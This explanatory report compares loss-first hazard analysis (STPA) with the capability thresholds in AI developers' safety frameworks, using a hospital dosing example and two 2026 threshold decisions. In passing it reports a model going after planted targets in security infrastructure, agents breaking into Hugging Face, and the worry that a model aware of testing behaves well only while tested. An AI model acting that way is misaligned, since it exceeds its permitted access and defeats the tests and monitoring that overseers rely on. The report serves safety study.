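# Starting AI hazard analysis from unacceptable losses instead of dangerous capabilities

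## Losses, hazards and capabilities, and the two orders of analysis

Hazard analysis means working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause serious harm. Engineers developed its methods for missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) now face the same task, and they mostly use capability-first analysis, which starts with the model. They list what it might be able to do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They then test for each item and tie safeguards to the results.

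Loss-first analysis starts with unacceptable outcomes and works backwards through the people, software and rules that should prevent them. Its best-developed form is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas. People who start from losses and people who start from capabilities use the same terms but don't always mean the same things by them, and most of the confusion is over "hazard".

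### What counts as a hazard

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as death or injury, property damage, a leak of sensitive information, or a failed mission. Analysts state a loss without its cause, because naming a cause would narrow their search before the analysis begins. "Loss of life" therefore qualifies as a loss, but "brake failure" and "human error" don't.

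Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". Their example is a nuclear power plant. Engineers can't control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. So the release is the hazard, the wind and the city are part of the environment, and any resulting deaths are the loss. The release is still a hazard if the wind carries the material away from the city and nobody dies.

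A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss and that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to deaths given bad enough luck, but it isn't a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. A hydraulic leak is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, because it describes only one component.

Analysts usually write a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet, by negating a hazard. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation". A constraint can also cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a device at this stage, because "install a collision avoidance system" may rule out a better solution.

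The older definition is still widely used. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), written for people who draft product standards, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". It sorts hazards by source, such as mechanical, electrical, thermal, chemical or biological. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), keeps the definition. The occupational-health standard ISO 45001 (2018) has a close variant, which the EU's railway agency reproduces in its glossary (ERA's *Hazard* entry).

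If a hazard is a source of harm, a sharp edge is a hazard whether or not anyone is near it. ISO/IEC accept that, on this definition, "All products and systems include hazards", so the aim is to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Leveson and Thomas instead treat a hazard as a state that the system should never enter.

A capability such as a model's knowledge of toxicology is a potential source of harm, so it counts as a hazard on the older definition. It doesn't on the STPA definition, because it is a property of one component, and often one that the model needs for its ordinary work. A capability can still be part of a hazard. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with limited supervision) on its own systems. One of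 their hazards reads "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". A more capable model creates this hazard only if the safeguards haven't been updated to match it, and a weaker model might also create it if someone has granted it more autonomy than the safeguards allow for.

The definitions are closer than they first appear, because ISO/IEC also define a "hazardous situation", in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a careful analyst could get from there to something like a system state. Writing about AI, though, tends to use the terms loosely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies safety engineering to frontier AI, but even it introduces its case study as being about two "hazardous events", one of which is "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).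 A capability is not an event, so the phrase presumably refers to the use of those capabilities.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it or if the model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operators don't share. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues gave skills in deception, cyber offence and weapons design as examples. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

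Few skills are dangerous in themselves. Skill in organic chemistry counts as a dangerous capability only once someone has described a person who wants to make a nerve agent and the step at which that person gets stuck. That description is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a given harm and by which steps. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, nobody can define a dangerous capability without one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls much the same exercise "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

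The 2023 rule of thumb and the STPA definition of a hazard both assume the worst about the surroundings, but they define the surroundings differently. Under the rule of thumb, the surroundings are everything outside the model. The analyst assumes a malicious user or a hostile model and asks only whether the model's capabilities would be enough to cause harm. Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, so reviewers, monitoring software and approval procedures are part of the system, and the analysis can examine them for flaws. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which tried STPA on AI systems in three case studies, drew the boundary around the processes of development and use rather than around the model.

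### One hospital, two analyses

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions. The model reads the patient's record and proposes a drug and a dose. A doctor then signs the order, the pharmacy releases the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

A capability-first team starts by asking whether the model's knowledge of drugs could help someone make a poison. The team writes a threat model, perhaps of an employee with a grudge, and turns the steps in it into test questions. It runs the model on these questions and compares the score with a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. If the score is low, the team usually argues that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the capability, and so this risk calls for no mitigation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes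 this argument.

A loss-first team starts with the loss, "a patient dies or suffers serious injury from treatment". The hazard is "an approved order exceeds the safe dose for the patient's weight", and the worst-case environment is a frail patient who can't tolerate any excess. The safety constraint is therefore that no approved order may exceed that dose. The team then asks how an order could violate this constraint.

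Suppose a ward's scale reads in pounds, but the form doesn't show a unit for weight and the software treats the number as kilograms. A nurse weighs a child at 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, and types 44. The dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, so the model drafts an order for 440 milligrams instead of 200. The doctor sees that the arithmetic is done and signs the order, knowing that the pharmacy checks doses. The pharmacy's software checks the dose against the recorded weight, and they match. The pharmacist sees the doctor's signature and releases the drug. If the lethal dose is not much higher than the effective one, the child dies.

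Nobody checked whether the dose was right for the child. The doctor believed that the pharmacy did this, and the pharmacist believed that the doctor already had. The model calculated correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly observes that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. The poison test, like a test of any other dangerous capability, would give the same score whether or not anyone checks the dose.

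Someone using the older definition might have trouble saying where the model fits in this story, because the obvious source of harm is the drug and the model produces only information. The medical-device standard ISO 14971 lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard. But the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, reports that this example often confuses manufacturers, because wrong information can't directly harm anyone.

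The example favors loss-first analysis. A routine test of dosing accuracy might include a few absurd patient weights and show that the model doesn't question them. But that isn't a test for a dangerous capability, and whoever included those weights was probably already thinking of an overdose. The loss-first team also missed the poisoner, because the loss it wrote covered only patients harmed by treatment. If it had written "anyone dies through use of the hospital's systems", tracing backwards would have led it to the employee with a grudge, and it would then have needed a capability test to find out whether the model could help that employee.

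### Direction and theory of accidents

STPA differs from most older methods in two ways that people often confuse, so the result in the hospital may not be due to the starting point alone. One difference is the direction of the analysis, which can run from an outcome back to its causes or from a part of the system forward to its effects. The other is the underlying theory of whether accidents come from components that fail or from inadequate control over how components interact.

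Fault tree analysis shows that the two don't always go together. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with OR gates (any one is enough) and AND gates (all must happen). If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities roughly add. In the hospital, the top event might require a wrong draft that both the doctor and the pharmacist miss. With invented rates of 1 in 100 for the wrong draft and 1 in 20 for each miss, the tree gives a probability of 1 in 40,000. If the pharmacist instead passes whatever the doctor has signed, there is only one real check, and the probability is twenty times higher, at 1 in 2,000. Fault trees can represent a dependence like this,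 but only if the analyst already knows about it.

A fault tree starts from the outcome, as STPA does, but Leveson and Thomas class it with the traditional methods because it explains the outcome as a chain of failure events. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the components, then asks how each could fail and what would follow. Leveson and Thomas tell readers who are looking for the causes of a hazard that "the goal is not to do a FMEA".

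Their case against the failure theory rests on accidents in which every part did what its specification required. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was expected, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA starts from a failed component, and here there was none. STPA treats safety as a control problem. The analyst examines the model that each controller (a person, team, program or institution that issues commands or constraints) had of the thing it controlled, and why it had that model. For the lander, this means examining why the software registered a landing while the craft was still descending.

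| | Accidents come from failed components | Accidents come from inadequate control of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **From outcome back to cause** | Fault tree analysis | STPA |
| **From part forward to effect** | FMEA | Functional Resonance Analysis Method (approximate fit) |

The method in the last cell examines how ordinary variation in everyday work can build up into a hazardous condition without any single control failing. Carlucci and colleagues used it alongside STPA. It belongs in the bottom row because it starts from what people and machines routinely do, though its theory concerns variability more than control.

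Capability lists don't fit this grid well. The testing belongs in the bottom row, because the team examines one part, the model, and infers what could follow. But the threat modelling that comes before the testing works backward from a severe harm to the capability that would enable it. Capability-first analysis therefore includes some reasoning from outcomes, though that reasoning tends to stop once it reaches the model.

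The columns are a worse fit. Capability tests share one assumption with the failure methods, that examining a component on its own shows how it will behave in the whole system. But a capability is not a failure, because a model that passes a weapons test is working well, and making it more reliable makes the problem worse. The tests don't belong in the control column either, since taken alone they don't describe who constrains the model or what those people can see. The longer lists come closer to that column. The European Commission chapter names 14 model capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, then adds tendencies such as misalignment and circumstances such as the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. But "level of human oversight" is still an entry on a list, and to find the unchecked dose someone would have to ask who oversees what, and on what information.

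All this makes it harder to answer the question for the rest of the report, which is whether starting from losses would reveal AI hazards that listing capabilities misses. Replacing a capability list with STPA changes the direction of analysis, the theory of accidents and the system boundary all at once, so if STPA reveals a new hazard, starting from losses may not be the reason. A careful analyst who drew a fault tree around the whole hospital, not just the model, might have found the scale that reads in pounds.

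## How lists of dangerous capabilities are made and used

Before a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, someone has to decide which harms are bad enough to test for.

### From a list to a commitment

Shevlane and colleagues published an early and influential list in 2023. Its nine entries are cyber offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation (a model copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running). Weapons acquisition is close to a harm in itself, whereas situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) matters mostly because it could help a misaligned model behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test both whether a model could cause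 extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to.

A list of dangerous capabilities doesn't commit a developer to act on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, with the idea of attaching commitments to such a list. Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined capability levels, matched each with protections, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

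Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, used the term "if-then commitments" for promises that if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y, and must delay release or further development until those protections are in place. X is the "tripwire", and his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes candidates, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The conditional form lets people who disagree about when such a model will arrive agree on what a developer should do when it does.

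Most of the leading developers now have a policy of this type. METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found much the same parts in each, including capability thresholds, evaluations, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards on use, and conditions for stopping. GovAI describes the policies as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

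### From a severe harm to a test score

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with threat modelling. Staff ask how a frontier model could lead to severe harm, using internal research and, where they think it appropriate, advice from academics, domain experts, industry bodies and the US government. Other developers do something similar. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at how several of them describe this stage and found expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

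OpenAI then chooses which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) would not allow the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor.
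5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a loss in the STPA sense. Most of the criteria are about this outcome: how bad it is, whether it is new, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a path leads to it. Only the measurability criterion is mainly about testing. The capability list therefore already depends on a loss, and "capability-first" describes what the testers do more accurately than how OpenAI chose the tests.

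OpenAI's criteria also led it to exclude some capabilities. It had tracked persuasion in the previous version but dropped it in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles those risks through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to a "research category", which it studies but doesn't track in the same way. A nuclear explosion would be severe enough, but OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

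Even within one company, a different definition of the loss can go with a different list. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the EU, and it counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. The lower threshold may not fully explain the different list, since the laws also influence which risks a company has to cover. OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before it, so by its own account the capability method fits at least one of its risk categories badly.

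OpenAI set two thresholds for each tracked capability. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A "Critical" capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must be "counterfactual", meaning it lets the novice do more than they could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

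The threshold describes a person, a task and a baseline, but not the thousands of deaths, and the tests are one step further from that loss. OpenAI can't ask novices to make a pathogen, so its testers use questions and tasks covering five stages of the process: coming up with the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, formulating it and releasing it. Some of the questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work. For automated tests of this type, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores it has decided would suggest that a model may have reached the real threshold.

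The testers try to measure what a determined adversary could get out of the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can commission "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or laboratory studies with human participants.

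A tester can run the whole automated suite on a new model without thinking about deaths. The score is relevant to deaths only because experts judged earlier that these questions are a proxy for the task, and that a novice who can do the task could cause the harm. Those judgements may well be right, but testers can't tell from the score whether they are.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the scores along with other evidence and recommends what to do. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff must write a report on the safeguards. They identify each way the severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, match it with safeguards, state how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. They consider a malicious user and a misaligned model separately. The company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a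 board committee.

This safeguards report starts from a harm and works back through a particular deployment, much as a loss-first team does. But it does so only for models that have crossed a threshold, and only for the harm attached to that threshold. If the model that drafted prescriptions in the hospital had scored low on weapons questions, it would never have reached this stage, and nobody would have had a reason to look at the ward's scale.

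### What the developers' thresholds have in common

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 2026. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses the term "critical capability level" for a threshold. The table compares how these two companies and OpenAI treat the less demanding of their weapons thresholds.

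| Policy | Areas with thresholds | A weapons threshold, in short | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, for a novice creating a known biological or chemical threat | Stronger security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Classifiers that block dangerous requests, controlled access for trusted users, red-teaming and security measures |
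| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Review of a safety case before external release, and a recommended level of security |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe almost the same person, someone with a little technical training who couldn't make the weapon alone. Google DeepMind includes the loss in its threshold, since "expected harm" depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. This is closer to what people care about, but testing the model alone can't show whether the threshold has been met.

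Anthropic's column heading is "Capability or usage threshold", and one of its entries is at least as much about usage as capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate ability to act autonomously and evade detection. Such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A company could cross this threshold just by giving the same model more access. The entry is much closer to a hazard as Leveson and Thomas define it, a state of the whole system, than to anything on the 2023 list.

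Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can also be met by a speedup, if a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. A company detects these speedups by observing its own research, not by testing a model before using it. OpenAI calls its speedup criterion a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent.

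The "then" half of these commitments is less firm than the "if" half. In version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that, among other conditions, it announces the adjustment publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

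OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, for Critical capabilities, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified any. About sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have Critical capabilities.

### Two decisions in September 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

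OpenAI published its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

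OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence of Astra's skill is strong, but deciding that it met the threshold still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and no score determines how many is enough. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described cover a browser and an operating system.

The designation had practical effects, some before it was final. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after 7 August the company monitored all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for Astra workloads, many of which stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but that is harder to attribute to the threshold because it followed an incident in July in which other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company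 Hugging Face.

For the release, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch the rest. OpenAI also tested what the models were inclined to do, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, by giving them very hard hacking tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

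OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. The threshold made the company delay and spend money, but OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and decided what safeguards were enough to proceed.

The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team with recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The consequences of the weapons it has in mind could match or exceed those of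 COVID-19.

Anthropic responds differently at each level. At CB-1 it maintains its existing protections against people seeking known weapons. At CB-2 it would cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and share proposals for early detection with policymakers. With a single threshold for "dangerous in biology", Anthropic would have had to either apply the wider restrictions now or wait too long to apply any.

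### The case for starting from capabilities

The best argument for starting from dangerous capabilities is that the method can cover situations nobody has thought of. Developers sell a general-purpose model to hospitals, schools, banks and millions of individuals. No analyst can map the controls in all of those places, but a capability test needs only the model. If a model can't help a novice make a pathogen even when testers have removed its refusals and given it the best tools, it can't do so anywhere else, whatever controls are in place. OpenAI relied on this reasoning for years. It wrote in 2025 that, for the risks it tracked, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

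The argument depends on the tests being good enough to show that the model lacks the ability, which is why OpenAI's caution about lower bounds matters. It also stops working once a model has the ability. Nobody can now argue that Astra is too weak to attack a well-protected system, so safety depends on who has access, what the model refuses, and whether monitors notice in time. The company can still learn from capability tests that it is in this position, and can do so before release, when changing course is easiest.

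A threshold fixed in advance is also harder to argue away. When a model is finished, the company has spent the money and has customers waiting, and people under that pressure easily find reasons to proceed. If the company has already published the condition, employees and outsiders can ask whether it holds. Anthropic describes this "forcing function" as a past success of its policy. OpenAI has gone further in one respect by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It did this in August with Astra, several weeks before it had the evidence for a firm judgement. The advantage shrinks as developers loosen what they have promised to do when a model crosses a threshold.

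Safeguards also take compute and engineering time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored (the computing power that models use when they run). Isolating the research systems took substantial engineering work and delayed other research. No company is likely to do this for every model and every possible harm, so someone has to decide where the effort goes. Asking "could this kill thousands of people in a way that wasn't possible before?" is a reasonable way to decide. OpenAI says it sets the bar this high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Critics reply that some severe harms don't involve any listed capability, but even if they are right, the harms that do still deserve the attention.

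People who favour loss-first methods mostly accept this. Carlucci and colleagues call model-focused assurance the dominant approach for frontier AI and present their own methods as complementing it. Mylius likewise recommends using STPA to supplement capability thresholds and model evaluations, or to check what they cover.

### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI has concluded that its thresholds are not enough. In August 2026 it wrote that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and it promised a revision that would better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For now, OpenAI only aspires to make this documentation a safety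 case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

By November, OpenAI was holding one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access depends on the deployment, so reviewers could reach different conclusions about two copies of the same model. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, relying more on isolation during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave.

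Thresholds remain part of OpenAI's plans, in a more general form. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level, measured by perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

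Unlike skill in virology or hacking, perplexity is not tied to a particular harm. Altman and Brockman worry that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A general measure suits that worry because no one has to guess which skill will cause the trouble, but it doesn't show how control would be lost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposed criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

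## Deciding which losses are unacceptable, and to whom

OpenAI counts harm to people as "severe" only when it kills or gravely injures thousands, but a children's hospital would regard a single fatal overdose as unacceptable. A loss-first analysis starts by deciding which losses are unacceptable. This is a value judgement, so measurement cannot prove either threshold wrong. The choice matters because the analyst then looks only for causes of the chosen losses.

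### Writing a loss down

In Leveson and Thomas's procedure, analysts list the people and organisations with a stake in the system, find out what each values or wants from it, and turn each answer into a loss. If someone values human life, the loss is "loss of life", and if a power company wants to generate electricity, it's "loss of power generation". Management, regulators or customers can also decide which losses the analysis must cover.

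The rule against naming a cause in a loss is easy to break by accident. Suppose the hospital with the ambiguous scale writes its loss as "a patient dies from a wrong dose", and to prevent overdoses it has a nurse reweigh every patient before an order goes through. At three minutes an order and 400 orders a day, this takes 20 hours of nursing time a day, and some patients wait longer for drugs they need. If one of them dies waiting, that death isn't among the losses the team listed. "A patient dies" would have covered both kinds of death, so the team would have had to weigh the overdoses prevented by reweighing against the harm from delay.

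Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to document any loss they decide to leave out. This may be their most useful rule, because a reviewer can object to a written exclusion more easily than to an unwritten one. In the hospital, a line reading "excluded: deaths from anything other than treatment" might have led someone to think of the employee with a grudge.

The list of losses should be fairly short so that analysts can rank it. They trace every later result back to one or more losses, so ranking the losses lets them rank the results. In the handbook's examples, "aircraft violate minimum separation" traces to four losses, including loss of life and loss of customer satisfaction. Most people would rank those two in the same order, but forty losses would be much harder to rank. Leveson and Thomas set no limit on the number of losses, and their rule of thumb of seven to ten items applies to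 hazards.

### The developer's losses and everyone else's

In their analysis of an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues wrote the six losses from the developer's point of view. One is the loss of intellectual property, such as when thieves copy a model's weights. For society, the same theft may mean that a dangerous model is spreading beyond anyone's control.

A company and the public would both like to prevent the theft of a model's weights, so here it may not matter much whose loss the analyst writes down. It matters more when the company decides to publish the weights. Anyone can then remove the model's safeguards, but an analysis of the company's losses would find no hazard because the company has lost nothing it wanted to keep. It also matters when a company lists "loss of reputation", because the company can reduce that loss by keeping an accident quiet, while outsiders may need to hear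 about the accident to protect themselves.

Carlucci and colleagues concede that the developer's perspective "appears to understate the stakes". They keep it because mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. That is a fair reason to limit the hazards to things the company controls, but a weaker reason to limit the losses. Leveson and Thomas explicitly allow losses involving things outside the designers' control, such as deaths in the city near a nuclear plant. An AI company could likewise list deaths among the public and still confine its hazards to its own models, staff and computers.

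### Outcomes that some people want

Everyone agrees that an air crash is a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out in *From Silos to Systems* that engineers have traditionally used STPA where this kind of consensus exists, and that it doesn't exist for AI. People dispute which harms AI systems cause, and whether an outcome is acceptable often depends on the context.

They reply that STPA doesn't need a consensus, because it defines losses by what stakeholders value. In their version, a loss occurs when someone disregards or violates a stakeholder's value, so the method covers harms such as unfair treatment as well as deaths and damaged property. An artist who values credit for her work and a company that values cheap images can both put a loss on the list, and the analysis records who objects to what. Carlucci and colleagues make a similar point about the other judgements in STPA. Different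 analysts would plausibly reach different results from the same sources, and the method makes their choices auditable but doesn't remove them.

The reply works when people's losses differ but are compatible, and less well when one person wants the system to do something that another person considers a loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. The agency would regard a missed threat as a loss, but someone whose private messages the agents read might regard the monitoring itself as a loss, even if it works perfectly.

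This causes trouble when the analyst moves on to hazards. For the agency, "the agents are reading private messages" is like "aircraft in flight", a state the system needs to be in, but the other person wants to prevent that state. No safety constraint can satisfy both. The analyst can record the conflict and look for narrower losses that both sides agree are unacceptable, such as the leak of an innocent person's messages. Whether the agency should run the system at all is a political question, and whoever commissions the analysis has usually answered it already.

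### Is loss of control a loss?

People who agree that losing control of an AI would be terrible disagree about whether it's a loss or a hazard. In a 2025 post calling for a scale to rate the severity of loss of control, Francesca Gomez argued that it's a harm in its own right, like death or financial loss. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization*, she regards it as a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of its other consequences. The more common view is that it's a hazard, because people who depend on a system that nobody controls are in danger, but the harm hasn't happened yet.

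*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes the second view. It examines whether wars that don't involve great powers make AI catastrophes more likely, and it treats loss of control as a potential source of catastrophic harm. It splits the expected harm into two factors, the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. A war might increase both, for example by giving people a reason to deploy systems they can't adequately control.

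The two views can lead to different priorities. Suppose a company cuts the damage an uncontrolled AI agent could do by 90% by keeping its agents away from power grids and payment systems. If loss of control matters only because of that damage, the company has removed 90% of the expected harm. But if control itself accounts for half of what people stand to lose, the company has removed only 45%, and it has more reason to spend its next dollar on preventing loss of control.

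*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes losing control of an AI from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. Either can happen without the other, and people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining it. For example, a supermarket chain's ordering system might keep the shelves full even though nobody can stop it. In another chain, anyone might be able to switch the system off, but doing so would empty the shelves because the staff no longer know how to order by hand.

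Distinguishing hazards from losses resolves most of the disagreement. "Nobody can stop the ordering system" is a hazard, and "the town can't feed itself" is a loss. Gomez is still right that control can matter for its own sake, because most people would object to losing their say over how their country is run even if they were well fed. But her description of the harm as psychological seems too narrow, because people who never notice that they have lost their say have still lost something they value, even though they feel no distress.

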